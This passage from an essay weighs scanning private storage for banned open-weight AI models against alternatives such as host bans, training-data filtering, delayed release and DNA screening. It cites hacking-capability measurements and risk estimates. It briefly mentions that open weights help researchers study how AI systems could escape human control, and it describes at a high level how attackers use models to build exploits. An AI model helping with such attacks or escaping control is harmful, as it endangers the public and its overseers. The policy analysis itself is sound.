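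The models that fit on personal computers are also improving fast. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025, according to its *Open-weight models* page, that models small enough for consumer graphics processors matched the best models' performance within a year or less. Simon Willison judged that Qwen 3.8 27B would have rivalled the best proprietary models a year earlier, which fits that pattern. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could run on a good home computer by about spring 2027. Scanning home computers would then address more of the danger than it does now, but it would also search the computers of many more harmless owners.

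Home users still can't run the largest open models. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as being in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes. Many people pay a company to run such a model for them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reported in August 2026 that a single hosting company was handling 40 trillion tokens a day. Someone who uses a model this way has no copy for a scan to find, although the hosting company knows which model it is running and could refuse to run it.

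Many attackers are also abroad. HRF reports that, according to researchers, Kimsuky, a hacking group controlled by North Korea, is preparing to run its own AI models to write malicious software and analyse stolen data. A British or American scan would not reach Kimsuky's computers. The illustrative 0.8 for *S* is therefore much too high for hacking by foreign states. It is also somewhat high for a pandemic, which can start anywhere.

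### Whether anyone could act in time

Officials would have to test a new model, decide to ban it and add it to the list before any scan could find it. That might well be early enough to stop someone from making a pathogen, since the laboratory work could last months, but a cyberattack can be over in hours.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. They did this for six releases of the browser, at a cost of only roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who did the same would have to attack before users received the update, perhaps long before a scan reported the model.

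The UK's AI Security Institute measured the cost of longer attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). In one test, an attacker must complete 32 steps in a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model did worse, but at that price an attacker could afford dozens of attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results overstate how easily the models would break into a well-protected company.

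A 50% chance of acting in time therefore looks optimistic for hacking, but it might be too low for biological weapons if investigators could tell the one dangerous owner from everyone else who had kept the model.

### What a user could turn to instead

Taking a model away from somebody achieves little if another model will do the same job. The gap between open and closed models is the best evidence of how soon an equally capable replacement is likely to appear.

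*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

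Judging by those two figures, a ban on one model, or on one country's models, might achieve little. Someone in the United States who lost Kimi K3.1 Pro could legally download Ergo and give up about 84 days of progress. Ergo may be less useful than Kimi for a particular crime, since a general score doesn't measure that, but 84 days is a small loss for someone planning something over a year.

Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap in the length of task that models can complete at about 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so the private tests may measure the gap better.

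Open models trail further in hacking. Lee and Barry (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

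An attacker may therefore prefer a closed model, if they can get access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. Some attackers evidently already have a substitute that leaves no weights on their disks, so a guess of 0.5 for *N* could be too high for them.

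*N* may be higher for models that generate child sexual abuse images. An offender with technical skills can tune another image generator, but one who relied on somebody else's model may not know how. Confiscating that model could leave them without a replacement until they found another supplier.

### What attackers have done so far

In October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the danger from open hacking models had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had by then reached the level of Claude Mythos, but more than a month after its weights came out, there was little public evidence of new damage. Lambert expected such models to speed up existing cybercrime without making it a different kind of threat.

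Researchers then disclosed one critical software flaw after another, and reports of break-ins increased, in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and Lambert thinks people are good at coping and at fixing urgent problems.

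British officials' statements changed during the same period. On 3 November they said experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had reportedly used the leading tool, Artex, to break into the European Commission.

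The agency added that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Scanning would seem to add little if every organisation followed that practice, but many don't, so it could still prevent some attacks. The reports don't show how many, because the agency does not separate attacks using open models from those using resold access to closed ones.

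### Estimates of future deaths

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, written in mid-2025, estimates that releasing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. This is relative to a world in which nobody releases such weights and closed models have good safeguards.

The essay bases its estimate on COVID-19, which it says killed around 30 million people, and assumes that open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean only 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. The essay mentions the possibility of a deadlier pandemic, and the risk that one well-publicised attack would inspire others.

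Nobody can check these figures against past events. The essay calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to cause a pandemic. One reader replied that 0.1% seemed too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have ways to do far more damage than they usually attempt.

Even so, the estimate allows a rough calculation. If scanning worldwide removed 6% of the risk, it would save 6,000 lives a year. A country of 300 million people has about 4% of the world's population, so if dangerous users are spread evenly, scanning that country alone would save about 240 lives a year worldwide. In the earlier illustration, scanning had to save 300 lives a year to justify harm worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people. The estimate of 240 falls short of that, but a modest change in any of the guesses would reverse the result.

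Other defences would lower the benefit of scanning. The essay suggests that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the biological risk from these early models. If it removed 70%, the same scan would save only about 72 lives a year but would reduce everybody's privacy just as much.

Someone can accept the estimate without supporting a ban. The essay concludes that releasing such models is probably worth the deaths, because open weights help outside researchers study how AI systems could escape human control, a danger its author considers far larger. Its conclusion differs for more powerful models, such as those that could greatly speed up AI research or the design of new biological weapons.

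### Measures that search nobody's files

MacCarthy's preferred ban on hosts would stop new downloads but would not remove existing copies. It would work best against careless users, whom scanning also catches best, so the two measures overlap.

Suppose that hosts, by removing the model, keep 60% of careless users from ever getting it. A scan could then affect only the other 40%, and would remove about 16% of the original risk from careless users, instead of the 40% it would remove if hosts did nothing. If removal kept out just 10% of determined users, the scan would still remove about 5% of the risk they posed. A more effective ban on hosts therefore leaves less risk for a scan to remove, and a larger share of the remaining risk comes from determined users, whom scans are worst at finding.

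Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot did this with cyberattack material before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still much better at hacking than the previous one.

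Filtering worked far better in the biological experiment described in *The Open-Weight Problem*, where models did little better than chance on the dangerous topics. One likely reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove, while knowledge about dangerous viruses is easier to separate from other knowledge. The experiment also used much smaller models than Kimi. Every defence the researchers tried failed when an attacker both retrained the model and gave it the missing information.

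*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* guesses that removing virology data, or making a model unlearn it, might cut the biological risk to a half or a third, a reduction of 50% to 67%, compared with 6% for a scan aimed at determined users. Both numbers are guesses, but the difference is large, and filtering exposes nobody's files. However, filtering requires every developer who can build a dangerous model to cooperate.

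A developer can also delay releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking tests but withheld the weights until selected security companies and other partners had spent two weeks evaluating the model. Two weeks is enough to find and fix some urgent flaws, but the model was still good at turning Firefox's fixes into attacks afterwards.

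| Measure | Effect on copies already in private hands | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by hosting sites | None | Hosts, and people who want to download the model |
| Filtering the training data | None | Developers, and users who need the missing knowledge |
| Delaying release | None | Developers and their customers |
| Screening DNA orders | Makes them less useful for biological attacks | DNA suppliers and laboratories |
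| Scanning private storage | Finds those it can read and recognise | Everyone whose storage is scanned |

Scanning is the only measure in the table that could find existing copies. This is its main advantage, and it matters most when a dangerous model is already public and other defences are weak.

### Deterrence and delay

Supporters of scanning can object that the calculation leaves out people whom scanning would deter from downloading a prohibited model. Suppose a scan deters 30% of careless users and 5% of determined ones, and catches the rest at the rates assumed above. It would then remove about 58% of the risk from careless users and 11% from determined ones.

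The studies of chilling effects give this argument some indirect support. If the Snowden disclosures made people read less about terrorism on Wikipedia, then fear of surveillance can change behavior even when nobody has threatened punishment. But Wikipedia's readers were mostly ordinary people with little reason to take a risk. People in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" would be more likely to respond to a scan by encrypting the file.

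The case for delay has better evidence. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders, and Firefox is the clearest example. After Mozilla gained early access to Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both the better models and its engineers' improved methods for directing them. Such methods take time to develop, so a few extra months can help defenders a great deal.

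Other companies also made use of the time. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. The Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month that autumn.

However, Firefox's developers got their head start because Anthropic kept the weights private and gave them access first. Scanning starts after the weights are published, when anyone who wants them has had a chance to copy them. It could delay someone careless who loses their only copy, but not an attacker with an encrypted backup. The Firefox evidence is therefore a strong argument for delaying the release of dangerous weights, but a much weaker one for searching disks afterwards.

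A ban could also slow defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. This difference in speed is a good reason not to publish dangerous weights. Once they are public, though, hospitals and security companies would obey a possession ban and many attackers would not, so defenders would need an exemption before scanning began.
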